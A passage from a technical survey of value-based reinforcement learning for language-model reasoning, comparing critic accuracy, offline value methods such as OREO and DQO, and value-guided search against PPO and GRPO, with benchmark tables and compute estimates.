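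Both versions beat PPO on pass@10, and the half-offline version did best. PPO led on pass@1, with 8.4% against 6.3% for the half-offline version and 6.0% for the online one. Cohen and colleagues explain that PPO soon converges on a single solution per problem, which helps a single attempt but makes ten attempts little better than one. The fixed collection included human solutions and programs by a 70B model, so the gain from adding it may come as much from these stronger sources as from reusing data. The reported 85% speed-up over PPO comes from sending new weights to the generating machines every ten batches instead of after each one.

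One of their ablations tests whether values within a trace help. They took 50,000 traces, located the tokens where the chance of success changed sharply, and estimated that chance from ten continuations at each token they examined. Fitting the model's values to these estimates clearly improved performance, whereas adding the same continuations as ordinary traces, with only their final rewards, did not. The runs were short, but the control separates the effect of step-level values from that of extra data, which the comparisons of TBRM, ReVal and A*-PO with GRPO cannot do.

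Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) used only fixed data in *ShiQ*. Like OREO's loss, theirs applies the soft Bellman equation from every token to the end of the trace, but it computes each value from the logits instead of training a second network. They had already noticed the problem of the starting point and measured values relative to the reference model's. The first-token term of ShiQ's loss is ReVal's entire loss, up to a constant factor.

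ShiQ thus comes closest to an offline version of TBRM and ReVal, but Clavier and colleagues did not compare it with PPO or GRPO, or test it on mathematics or competition programming. With a 7B model and helpful and harmless conversation data, it matched CoPG, an offline method that trains on pairs of scored answers, and reached higher rewards than DPO and DRO. On a multi-turn tool-use benchmark that also gave rewards before the final turn, it did better than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO.

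The table gives percentages unless it states otherwise.

| Method | Traces on which the policy trained | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBRM, one answer per prompt | Fresh | PPO | 7B average 42.9, PPO 41.9 |
| TBRM, four answers per prompt | Fresh | GRPO, four answers | 7B average 45.4, GRPO 44.1 |
| TBRM, in the ReVal experiments | Fresh | GRPO, eight answers | 7B average 36.9, GRPO 38.4 |
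| ReVal | Last five rounds, each trace used about twice | GRPO, eight answers | 1.5B average 45.6, GRPO 43.4; 7B average 39.6, GRPO 38.4 |
| A*-PO, MATH | Fresh, with stored prompt values | PPO; GRPO, two answers | 7B MATH500 76.2, PPO 74.4, GRPO 73.2, in about half the time |
| A*-PO, long answers | Fresh, with stored prompt values | PPO; GRPO, two answers | Average 21.6, PPO 21.5, GRPO 21.0; pass@32 50.8, PPO 55.0, GRPO 49.2 |
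| OAPL, mathematics | From a model up to 50 iterations old | GRPO with importance sampling | Ahead on three competition sets |
| OAPL, code | Two fixed rounds | DeepCoder, trained with a GRPO variant | Equal or slightly better, with about a third of the samples |
| Soft Policy Optimization | Fresh, or half fresh and half fixed | PPO | Ahead on pass@10; pass@1 6.0 and 6.3, PPO 8.4 |
| ShiQ | Fixed | DPO, DRO and CoPG | Level with CoPG on conversation, ahead on tool use |

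## How accurate the learned step values are

A learned value improves credit assignment only if it is roughly accurate. Researchers can check this directly because a language model can continue from any partial solution. They give the model the prompt and the partial solution, sample many completions (often called rollouts), and compare the predicted value with the share of completions that reach the correct answer, which they treat as the true value.

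The "true" value is still an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 256 rollouts and a success rate of 50%. The test also takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 128 to 256 rollouts at 19 points in each of 64 answers, or at least 155,000 completions.

### PPO's critic against rollouts

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, ran this test on the critic of DeepSeekMath-7B while PPO trained the model on MATH. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the rollout estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded, and low values to ones that almost always did.

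They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the one with the highest success rate. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic stayed close to that for most of training. Some of the five steps probably had similar success rates, since most steps in their data hardly changed the chance of success. But estimates from a small number of rollouts picked the best step far more reliably, so the task was feasible.

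The critic's error grew towards the end of a trace. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can value them from memory, while later steps are more varied. The usual check on a critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which had indicated no problem. A critic can score well on this measure by assigning higher values to easy problems and promising answers, without identifying which step affected the outcome.

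VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts. By default, the current model generates nine completions from each step, and the step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the other settings they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO scored higher than both PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and its lead was larger on MATH. Accuracy also rose as the number of rollouts per step increased from one to three to nine. These results are good evidence that PPO's inaccurate values hurt its performance.

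Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration on the 7B model and up to five times as long on the 1.1B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took on the 7B model and a third of the time on the 1.1B model. However, VinePPO generates even more new text than PPO, so its success is evidence that accurate values help in general, but not evidence for offline training.

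Nine rollouts give only a rough estimate of a partial solution's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the closest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, are both off by more than 0.05. Yet VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the truth 70–90% of the time. Most partial solutions must therefore have been almost certain to either succeed or fail, so the critic's 65% is less impressive than it looks.

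### Critics on long reasoning traces

On long traces, a bad critic can ruin training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025; not the TBRM team) trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO on competition mathematics. The model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It solved only 5.6% of AIME problems.

They found two faults in how the critic learned. First, they had initialised it from a reward model, which is common practice. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. When it serves as a critic, the predicted value rises along the trace regardless of content, so each token seems to improve the answer. The advantages were therefore too high, especially for early tokens, and training favoured short answers. Second, they had used λ = 0.95 for the critic's targets. With this setting,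 the reward at the end of a long answer has almost no influence on the targets for early tokens, as in DQO's ablation.

The repaired method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy and trains the critic on that policy's answers with λ = 1, so the target is the actual outcome. During PPO training, the critic keeps λ = 1 while the policy uses a lower λ. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME and GRPO scored 35.8%. With answers up to twice as long, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two methods scored nearly the same on GPQA and competition programming, for which most of the training data was of little direct use.

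Another ablation shows that the repaired critic's values were useful. When the policy also used λ = 1, so that the critic supplied only a baseline, accuracy on AIME was 29.4%. Accuracy rose to 41.9% with the policy's λ at 0.99, which gives some weight to the critic's estimates of later states, and was 34.3% at 0.9. In DQO, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy. But DQO uses the same λ to train the value network and the policy, so the drop may have come from a badly trained value network. Bootstrapping for the policy alone might still help an offline method.

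In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made further changes and reached 60% on AIME 2024 with the same base model. Without the critic's pretraining, the score was 11%, and without separate λ values it was 33%. Removing any one of the other five changes lowered the score by 5 to 15 points. One of these five sets the policy's λ according to the length of the answer, using 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000.

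VAPO's score is ten points above the published result for DAPO, the GRPO variant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned values, because VAPO also imitates correct answers and changes how PPO clips its updates. Neither the VC-PPO nor the VAPO experiments checked the critic's values against rollouts, so they show that preparing the critic well makes training work but don't measure how accurate its values become.

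### Values that stay flat within an answer

Li and colleagues compared the predictions of a PPO critic trained with λ = 1 against success rates measured from rollouts, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The measured success rate often jumped between neighbouring points in an answer while the critic's prediction hardly moved, and sometimes the prediction moved in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

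They trace part of this to the critic's loss. With λ = 1, every position in a trace has the same target, the final reward R. If V_t is the prediction at position t and V̄ is the average prediction over the trace, the loss splits into two parts:

average of (V_t − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + average of (V_t − V̄)².

The second part penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within a trace. Suppose a model makes a mistake halfway through a failed solution, and the true values are 0.9 before the mistake and 0.1 after it. Measured against the final outcome of 0, a critic that predicts both values correctly has an average squared error of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while one that predicts 0.5 throughout has an error of 0.25.

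With enough traces, the accurate critic would still do better, because nine out of ten traces that pass through the first point succeed. But a long partial solution usually occurs in only one trace, so the critic has to learn its success rate from similar solutions. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which differ by a single token, produce nearly identical updates, which makes the critic's predictions at those positions more alike.

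SP³O applies the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. This reduced the squared error in the critic's values by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. The 8B model's scores were much closer, at 50.5%, 48.5% and 47.9% respectively. The spacing of the points matters, since the 4B model scored only 36.6% with three randomly placed points.

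GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline at every position, so it penalises a correct multiplication as much as the wrong subtraction that follows it.

If a PPO critic predicts nearly the same value throughout an answer, then at λ = 1 every token gets nearly the same advantage, as in GRPO. This could explain why PPO and GRPO often score similarly. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise suggest that poor critics may be why methods without a critic perform about as well as PPO.

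### Critics trained on a frozen policy

An offline value network can learn from the traces of one fixed model, which ought to be easier than following a changing policy, as PPO's critic must. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this case by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base and training critics to predict the outcomes of its answers. The critics had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The researchers then compared the predictions with rollouts on other problems. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply from seed to seed, so a changing policy is not the only obstacle to learning accurate values.

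Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic does too little computation. It reads the text once and outputs a number, but some value functions provably require more sequential steps than a single pass allows. They therefore trained a critic that reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its error fell more reliably with model size than an ordinary critic's did, and depended less on the random seed.

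The proof concerns specially constructed problems, though, and doesn't show that values in ordinary mathematics are this hard to compute. The flattening that Li and colleagues describe could also account for some of the ordinary critics' error, because those critics learned from the same outcome at every token. The written-reasoning critic had other advantages, including initial training on reasoning that GPT-5 wrote.

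### The values that OREO and DQO learn

OREO and DQO also work best when the targets run to the end of the trace. Every position in the trace then has the same target, apart from the KL terms, so their value networks may flatten in the same way. The evidence on their accuracy is mostly a few examples that the researchers selected, which show that the values can be right but not how often they are.

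In the OREO paper, Wang and colleagues compare two estimates of how good a step is. The explicit estimate is the change in the value network's prediction when the step is added. The implicit estimate is the advantage implied by the policy's probabilities, β log(π/π_ref). If the soft Bellman equation held exactly, the two would be equal. In a GSM8K problem, the incorrect line "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80" lowered the value network's prediction from 0.816 to 0.385, so the explicit estimate was −0.431. The implicit estimate changed much less but still ranked the correct line higher. In a harder example from MATH, only the explicit estimate ranked the correct step higher.

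Wang and colleagues suggest that the softmax bottleneck may cause this gap. The policy computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from one internal representation, and only a final linear layer distinguishes them. The value network takes the whole text, including the new step, as input, so it can represent the step's consequences more fully. This explanation fits single tokens better than whole lines, because the policy forms a new representation after each token it generates.

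The small β is a simpler explanation. At OREO's setting of 0.03, to match the change of −0.431, the policy would have to make the wrong line about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference policy does, and a short training run may not move it that far. The explicit values don't look like solutions of the soft Bellman equation either. At this β, a partial solution from which the reference policy succeeds only 1% of the time should have a soft value of 0.86. A prediction of 0.385 makes more sense as an ordinary success rate, which is what OREO's value network learns while the policy is still close to its starting point.

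Ji and colleagues give a similar example for DQO, Gemma's solution to a GSM8K problem. In the problem, Jorge has as many baseball cards as Matias, Matias has six fewer than Carlos, and Carlos has 20. The solution defines x as the number of cards Jorge and Matias each have and y as the number Carlos has, then wrongly sets x = y.

| Part of the solution | Value after it | Correct so far |
|---|---|---|
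| Heading of step 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Facts from the problem | 0.67 | Yes |
| Heading of step 2 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Definitions of x and y | 0.67 | Yes |
| x = y, y = x + 6, y = 20 | 0.10 | No |
| Heading of step 3 | 0.001 | No |
| x = x + 6, called a contradiction | 0.47 | No |
| Conclusion that there is no solution | 0.18 | No |

The value drops sharply at the first error, as it should. But it also rises by 0.13 after a heading that adds no mathematics, and it recovers to 0.47 when the solution reaches a contradiction. The recovery might be justified if Gemma often went back and corrected itself at such points, and rollouts could have shown whether it did. The trace also comes from the training set, so it doesn't show how the network handles new problems.

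Ji and colleagues used rollouts to add rewards within failed traces. They rewarded the opening part of a trace if at least one of twenty completions from it reached the right answer. This raised Gemma's accuracy by about 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 points on MATH. The gain may be small because an opening with one successful completion gets the same reward as an opening with twenty.

A value network can be useful without being well calibrated if it ranks candidate steps correctly. OREO's gains in beam search are indirect evidence that its values rank steps correctly to some extent.

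### Values going out of date

A value network fitted to one model's traces predicts how that same model would finish. As the policy improves, the old values become too low and can rank steps in the wrong order.

Suppose a model can start a problem by setting up equations or by trying numbers. It makes many algebra mistakes, so it succeeds 30% of the time after setting up equations and 50% of the time after trying numbers. Training then improves its algebra, and the success rates rise to 80% and 55%. Values learned before this training still rank trying numbers first, so using them would lead the improved model to avoid setting up equations, which now works better. Adding a constant to the old values would not fix this, because their ranking would stay the same.

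Shan and colleagues found that even GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it had too little information about the model that would finish the solution. So they gave their critic the model's size and recent average success rate as inputs, which improved the results throughout training. Yuan and colleagues concluded that matching the critic to the policy matters more when the initial policy is stronger, because a mismatched critic can quickly destroy reasoning patterns the model already has. *VAPO* sets the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's so that the critic can keep up with changes in the policy.

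In theory, the soft Bellman equation keeps the values from going out of date, because its solution is the value under the best policy, which doesn't change as the current policy learns. But early in training, the value network learns the old model's success rates. If the policy moves away from that model faster than the network approaches the solution, the values will be out of date.

DQO's importance weights are meant to correct for this mismatch, but they can only reweight endings already in the data. If the old model never completed the algebra correctly in the recorded traces, no weighting can show that the new model would.

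## Search guided by value models trained on fixed traces

Values go out of date because the policy they describe keeps changing. A developer can avoid this by freezing the language model and using the values only during generation. The language model proposes several continuations, a value model scores them, and generation continues from the best ones. The value model then has to predict the results of only one fixed policy, and it can be much smaller than the generator. However, the search adds computation to every query.

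### Reweighting single tokens

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, guide a frozen model one token at a time. The closed form of the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each token by exp(Q/β). As with A*-PO's prompt values, the reference policy's own attempts are enough to calculate this. If they succeed with probability p after a candidate token, the multiplier is

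p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p.

The network therefore only has to learn p, by classifying finished answers as right or wrong. Training needs no bootstrapping, and the target stays fixed. Since β is used only at the end, the same network works for any guidance strength.

An earlier method, controlled decoding, uses the multiplier exp(p/β), which puts the plain success rate p into a formula meant for soft values. With right-or-wrong rewards, both methods' multipliers rank tokens in the same order but differ in strength. Suppose β is 0.1, the usual setting in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and two tokens lead to success 80% and 20% of the time. Q♯'s multiplier is 4 times as large for the better token, while controlled decoding's is about 400 times as large. On a hard problem with success rates of 2% and 1%, Q♯'s multiplier is still about twice as large for the better token, but controlled decoding's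 is only about 1.1 times as large.

With other rewards, controlled decoding can choose the wrong branch. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the first branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while the second earns a reward of 1 in 5% of attempts and 0 in the rest. As β shrinks, controlled decoding settles on the first branch, but the best policy takes the second and follows the path to the reward of 1.

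In the experiments, a value model with 1 billion parameters guided two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote, the most common of eight answers sampled without guidance. All figures are percentages.

| Generator and test | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | Unguided, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 85.8 |
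| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3, MATH500 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH500 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 57.0 |

Q♯ was 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than controlled decoding, a small lead for tests of this size. The difference in KL divergence from the reference model was much clearer, with Q♯'s less than half that of controlled decoding in all four settings, as the multipliers above would suggest. A vote over eight unguided answers was more accurate than a single guided answer in every setting, but it takes eight times as much generation. Guidance also improved voting, since a vote over eight guided answers was 0.9 to 3.6 points more accurate than a vote over eight unguided ones.

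The same small value model also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a generator seventy times its size, from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH500. A value model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 64.1%. On the older Llama 3 70B, accuracy improved by only about one point for single answers and didn't improve for votes over eight answers.

Q♯ collects new data in each round of training, so it is not strictly offline. The guided model writes the opening of a solution, the unguided reference model finishes it from a random point, and the value network learns from the outcome. The new data is useful because guidance produces text that the reference model would rarely write, and a network trained only on the reference model's traces may be wrong about such text. A second round raised accuracy on held-out training problems modestly, from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH.

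Zhou and colleagues prove that, with more rounds, the guided policy approaches the best policy under the KL penalty. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true success rates and that the data comes from the guided policy, so it doesn't cover training on a fixed set of traces. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible actions, and it loosens as the reference model's success rate falls. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the bound is of little use for estimating how many traces a developer needs.

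Zhou and colleagues also compared Q♯ with methods that change the generator, on an artificial path-finding task. Several paths lead out from the centre of a graph, and the model must write the one that reaches a given end point. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns a shortcut: it picks the first node at random and follows that path to its end. With five paths, this works one time in five. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, failed to remove the shortcut, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Q♯ and controlled decoding came close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut is hard to train out of a model, whereas a separate value network can override it. However, the task was designed to make next-token prediction fail, and the comparison covers REINFORCE, DPO and a variant of DPO but not PPO or GRPO.

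*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scoring at every token takes about ten times the computation of ordinary generation when the value model is as large as the generator and scores ten candidates each time.

### Choosing among whole steps

OREO's value network scores whole steps instead. The search keeps B partial solutions, samples B possible next steps for each, and retains the best B of the resulting B² candidates. With B = 7, Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH over greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token). Here, OREO had trained both the value network and the generator, a 1.5B model, on the fixed traces. If greedy decoding scored about the same as the 77.3% and 52.5% reported for that model, the gains are about nine percentage points on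 each test.

This search generates 49 candidate steps for every step of the final solution, so it needs roughly 49 times as much generation as greedy decoding. A majority vote over 49 answers would be a fairer baseline. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote over eight answers raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by nearly 17 points without a value model. OREO's result is evidence that its values help to choose steps, but it doesn't establish that the search is better than voting with the same amount of generation.

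Beam search isn't possible in ALFWorld, the simulator of household tasks, because the agent can't predict how the environment will respond to an action. Wang and colleagues instead sampled several actions at each turn and took the one with the highest value. The success rate rose quickly as they sampled more actions and levelled off at about five actions per turn.

### Value-Guided Search

Long reasoning traces make steps harder to define. A single response from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, many of them in the middle of a thought. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore trained a value model that scores the text at any token. (This team overlaps with Q♯'s and is separate from the OREO and ReVal teams.) They built its training data as follows:

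1. Four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 14 solutions in all to each of about 50,000 competition problems.
2. Wang and colleagues cut each solution at four random points, and the 1.5B model wrote one completion from each. This gave 56 completions per problem.
3. An answer checker labelled each completion correct or incorrect, with a third label for those that ran out of space. Every token in a completion received the label of its outcome.
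4. Wang and colleagues dropped the problems without a single correct completion, roughly 10% of the total. About 2.5 million labelled traces remained.

A 1.5B classifier then learned to predict the label from the text up to each token, and its probability for "correct" serves as the value. The openings come from four models, so the classifier learns from varied text. The completions all come from one model, so the classifier has only one policy to predict. Using one completion per cut takes much less compute than the sixteen per step that Direct Advantage Policy Optimization needs, but it gives a noisier estimate.

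The generator writes in blocks of 4,096 tokens, with a limit of four blocks (16,384 tokens) per solution. With a budget of eight, it writes eight opening blocks in parallel, the value model scores them, and the search keeps the top four. The generator then writes two continuations of each, which makes eight candidates again, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished. The search picks the answer by a weighted vote over the finished solutions, using each solution's final value as its weight. With larger budgets, Wang and colleagues run several independent searches, which keeps the solutions more varied, and pool the votes.

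The value model's scores can clearly separate correct solutions from wrong ones. On a lottery problem, it gave 0.996 to a solution that reached the correct answer and 0.009 to one that contradicted itself and got the answer wrong. It was less reliable when a solution misread the problem but then reasoned coherently. One such solution, which moved a digit to the wrong place in an equation, still received 0.337.

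### What the values add to voting

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. A single answer from the 1.5B generator was correct 19.4% of the time, and an unweighted vote over 256 answers was correct 39.7% of the time. The table shows how different scoring models changed the result of that vote with the same budget. The Bradley–Terry model learned from pairs of finished answers in the same collection of traces. The other two baselines are process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps.

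| Scoring model | Weighted vote, % | Search and weighted vote, % |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model, 1.5B | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling many answers. Voting alone adds 20.3 points to the accuracy of a single answer, weighting the votes by value adds 3.5, and searching adds another 2.5, or three problems out of 120. The gain from search is small, and the search results varied by about one point across three runs, but a control experiment supports it. When Wang and colleagues kept blocks at random and used the value model only for the final vote, accuracy was lower across the budgets they tried.

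Best-of-N, which picks the single answer with the highest score, did worse than the weighted vote at every budget. Search didn't help when best-of-N was used to pick the final answer. A vote needs several high-scoring solutions to agree, so one overrated solution has less effect on the result.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process reward models were at a disadvantage, because their scores probably didn't suit the generator's long traces. Their low results therefore don't show that value learning beats step-by-step labels in general. The Bradley–Terry model is a better control because it was the same size as the value model and its training data came from the same source. The value model beat it by 2.6 points in the vote and 3.4 in the search, although the Bradley–Terry model trained on only about 122,000 pairs.

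Search had a smaller advantage over majority voting with the largest generator. With the 7B model and a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and an unweighted vote scored 50.5%. With the 14B model and a budget of 64, search scored 61.0% and the vote scored 59.6%. On AIME 2025, the 14B model did clearly worse with search (59.6%) than with the vote (67.0%). The value model was trained only on the 1.5B model's completions, and Wang and colleagues recommend training a new one for stronger generators.

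They chose the value model's checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2024 and compared block sizes and beam widths on the same competition, so that quarter of the test isn't independent. But search beat the unweighted vote by only one point there, and by seven to nine points on the other three competitions. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best. Much shorter blocks did worse because the search has to choose more often, which gives errors in the values more chances to misdirect it.

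The compute figures need two corrections. The abstract gives the 45.7% result for a budget of 64 generations, but the results table lists it for 256. Wang and colleagues also put the value model's share of the computation at well under 1%, because they count only one token per block, but the value model has to read the whole block to score it. A 1.5B generator needs about 49 trillion operations to write 16,384 tokens, and the 1.5B value model needs about the same to read them. Scoring therefore doubles the computation for the 1.5B generator and adds about 21% for the 7B generator and 11% for the 14B one.

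Running time should increase by less, since a model can read many tokens in parallel but must write them one at a time. Search also produced slightly shorter solutions, averaging 11,219 tokens compared with 12,793. Wang and colleagues report that search matches the accuracy of majority voting with much less computation. For the 1.5B generator, including the computation used for reading would roughly halve that advantage.

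### Searching with a model already trained by reinforcement learning

Search and online training can be combined. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B generator with PPO on the same cleaned problem collection, then guided its search with the existing value model. Search still outperformed both the weighted and the unweighted vote. This is notable because the value model had never been trained on completions from the PPO-trained policy, though they show the result only as a plot, for one small model.

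*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes a larger RL-trained system, an agent that answers questions by searching document collections. It was trained from GLM 4.5 Air with OAPL, the off-policy method covered earlier. On its developers' own benchmark of six tasks, KARL surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three parallel attempts and matched Claude Opus 4.6 with ten, so extra computation at inference can still improve results after reinforcement learning. These gains come from parallel attempts and don't measure what a value model would add. Ten attempts take about ten times the computation of one, although the paper reports that KARL remained cheaper than the closed models at equal quality.

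### What search costs compared with training

Online training requires a large amount of computation once, whereas search requires extra computation for every query. From the PPO run above, we can roughly estimate how many queries it takes for search to use as much computation as training. One unit is the computation a 1.5B model needs to write or read a full-length answer. A training pass takes about three units because it includes a backward pass.

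PPO uses nine units of compute per answer: one to generate it, two to run the reference model and the critic, and six to update the policy and the critic. GRPO has no critic and uses about five. The PPO run had 2,250 steps with a batch of 256 answers, or 576,000 answers if every step used a new batch. At that count, the run used about 5.2 million units, and a GRPO run with the same number of answers would use 2.9 million.

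Searching with a budget of N costs 2N units per query, half for writing and half for scoring. The trained model answers the same query once, for one unit. Dividing the cost of training by the difference gives the number of queries after which training becomes cheaper:

| Search budget | Extra units per query | Queries to recover the PPO run | Queries to recover the GRPO run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 346,000 | 192,000 |
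| 64 | 127 | 41,000 | 23,000 |
| 256 | 511 | 10,000 | 5,600 |

The break-even point would come sooner if measured in running time, because generating text takes longer than reading or training for the same number of operations, and it makes up more of the work in search than in PPO. If generation takes ten times as long per operation, search with a budget of 256 will have used as much time as the PPO run after about 3,700 queries.

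The table also assumes that the value model already exists. Training it took 128 H100 processors a day and five passes over 35.7 billion tokens, or about 33 million units. That is six times the estimated compute for the PPO run, not counting the compute used to generate the traces. A developer who had to train this value model for a 1.5B generator would never save enough compute to make up for the training. Wang and colleagues have released theirs, and OREO produces a value network as part of its training, so this separate training isn't always necessary.

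The same small value model can guide a larger generator, which changes the comparison with PPO. A PPO run with 576,000 answers from a 14B model and a critic of equal size would take about 48 million units of compute, more than training the value model. Search with a budget of 64 would then use less total compute than PPO for about the first 24,000 queries, again leaving out the compute needed to generate the traces. But for the 14B model, this search was only 1.4 points more accurate than an unweighted vote, which needs no value model.

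These estimates compare compute without accounting for accuracy. One answer from a trained model and a search over 256 answers won't generally be equally accurate, and the trained model can also use voting or search. A fair test would give both models the same compute per query and count the compute used to train each. Wang and colleagues combined search with PPO rather than comparing the two, but they did measure how PPO affects repeated sampling. The PPO-trained model did well with only a few attempts per problem. With 32 attempts, the untrained model was more likely to find at least one correct answer on AIME 2024 and on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. They suggest that PPO had made the model's solutions less varied. Online training may therefore help a developer who plans to sample many answers per query less than its single-answer scores would suggest.

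## What fresh samples add to a fixed set of traces

Most comparisons of value-based methods with PPO and GRPO vary both the loss and whether the model writes new traces during training, so a gap in accuracy could come from either. New traces could help because they may include correct solutions that the old ones lacked, and because the verifier can score the kinds of traces the model has begun to write.

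### Problems without a correct trace

Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and a developer records 20 attempts. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. About two in three problems of this difficulty therefore have no correct trace in the data.

| Success rate | Chance that 20 attempts include no correct one | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a correct one |
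|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |

When all 20 traces for a problem are wrong, rejection sampling has no correct trace to train on, DPO can't form a pair, and GRPO's advantages are all zero. An offline version of A*-PO would set a target log-ratio of 0 for every trace, which only keeps them at their reference probabilities. The objective behind PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 would lower the probabilities of all 20 traces but provide no signal about what should replace them.

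OREO and DQO can learn somewhat more from these failures because one value network trains on all the problems. If solutions to other problems usually fail after dividing by a variable without checking for zero, the network can predict a lower value after the same step in the unsolved problem. But every trace of the unsolved problem ends with a reward of 0. As the network fits these traces more closely, its predictions for them all approach 0, apart from the KL terms, and the difference in predicted value between good and bad steps disappears. Bootstrapped values, as in Q-SFT, have a similar limitation because the problem's own traces contain no reward to pass back to earlier steps.

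Sampling more attempts before training leaves fewer problems without a correct one. With the 128 attempts per problem that Direct Advantage Policy Optimization uses, only 7.5% of problems at this level would have no correct attempt.

Online training offers another way to get a correct attempt at these problems, because a better model writes the later attempts. GRPO also does badly on them at first, since 85% of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. But training on easier problems may raise the success rate on a problem like this to 10%, and then 57% of groups contain at least one correct answer. The improvement helps even if the total number of attempts stays the same. Twenty attempts by the starting model have a 33% chance of including a correct one, but if the model makes ten at the start and ten after reaching a 10% success rate, the chance is 72%. Iterative OREO can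 benefit in the same way between rounds.

If the model has no chance of solving a problem, new attempts don't help unless training on other problems changes that. Fresh sampling can also produce wrong answers that a flawed verifier accepts.

### Probability on unscored text

The probabilities of all possible traces add up to one, so when training makes some traces less likely, others must become more likely. An offline loss is computed only on the recorded traces, and the rest have no scores.

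Suppose a model starts a problem with method A in 70% of attempts, method B in 29% and method C in 1%. There is an 82% chance that none of twenty recorded attempts uses C. If all twenty use A or B and fail, and training makes those two methods ten times less likely, the probability of C rises to 90%, even though it was never tried and may be no better than A or B. Online training would soon test C, because the model would now use it in most new attempts. If those failed, the next updates would make C less likely again. Offline training can't make this correction because it collects no new attempts.

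This example is extreme, and most problems in a real data set have correct traces that training can make more likely. But any single 1,000-token solution has a tiny probability, so the model puts nearly all of its probability on text outside the data set, both before and after training. Whether that text is correct depends on how the updates generalise.

The KL penalty is only a partial safeguard. The objective averages the penalty over traces sampled from the current policy, so the penalty would include the shift to C. An offline method can calculate log-ratios only for the traces it has, and very different policies can satisfy the soft Bellman equation on all of them. OREO's extra regulariser would penalise a jump in the probability of C's first word, but not changes in what the model generates after that word.

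Oh and colleagues observed that correct traces lost probability in mathematics, which is a sign of this problem because other text must have gained that probability. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually dropped abruptly, which suggests that much of that text was wrong.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Theorists measure coverage as a ratio. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) divides the probability that a given policy reaches a step by the probability that the policy that generated the data reaches it, and takes the largest such ratio. If the reference policy generated the data and solves a problem 2% of the time, the ratio for the best policy is at most 50, because that policy can raise the share of correct traces from 2% to at most 100%.

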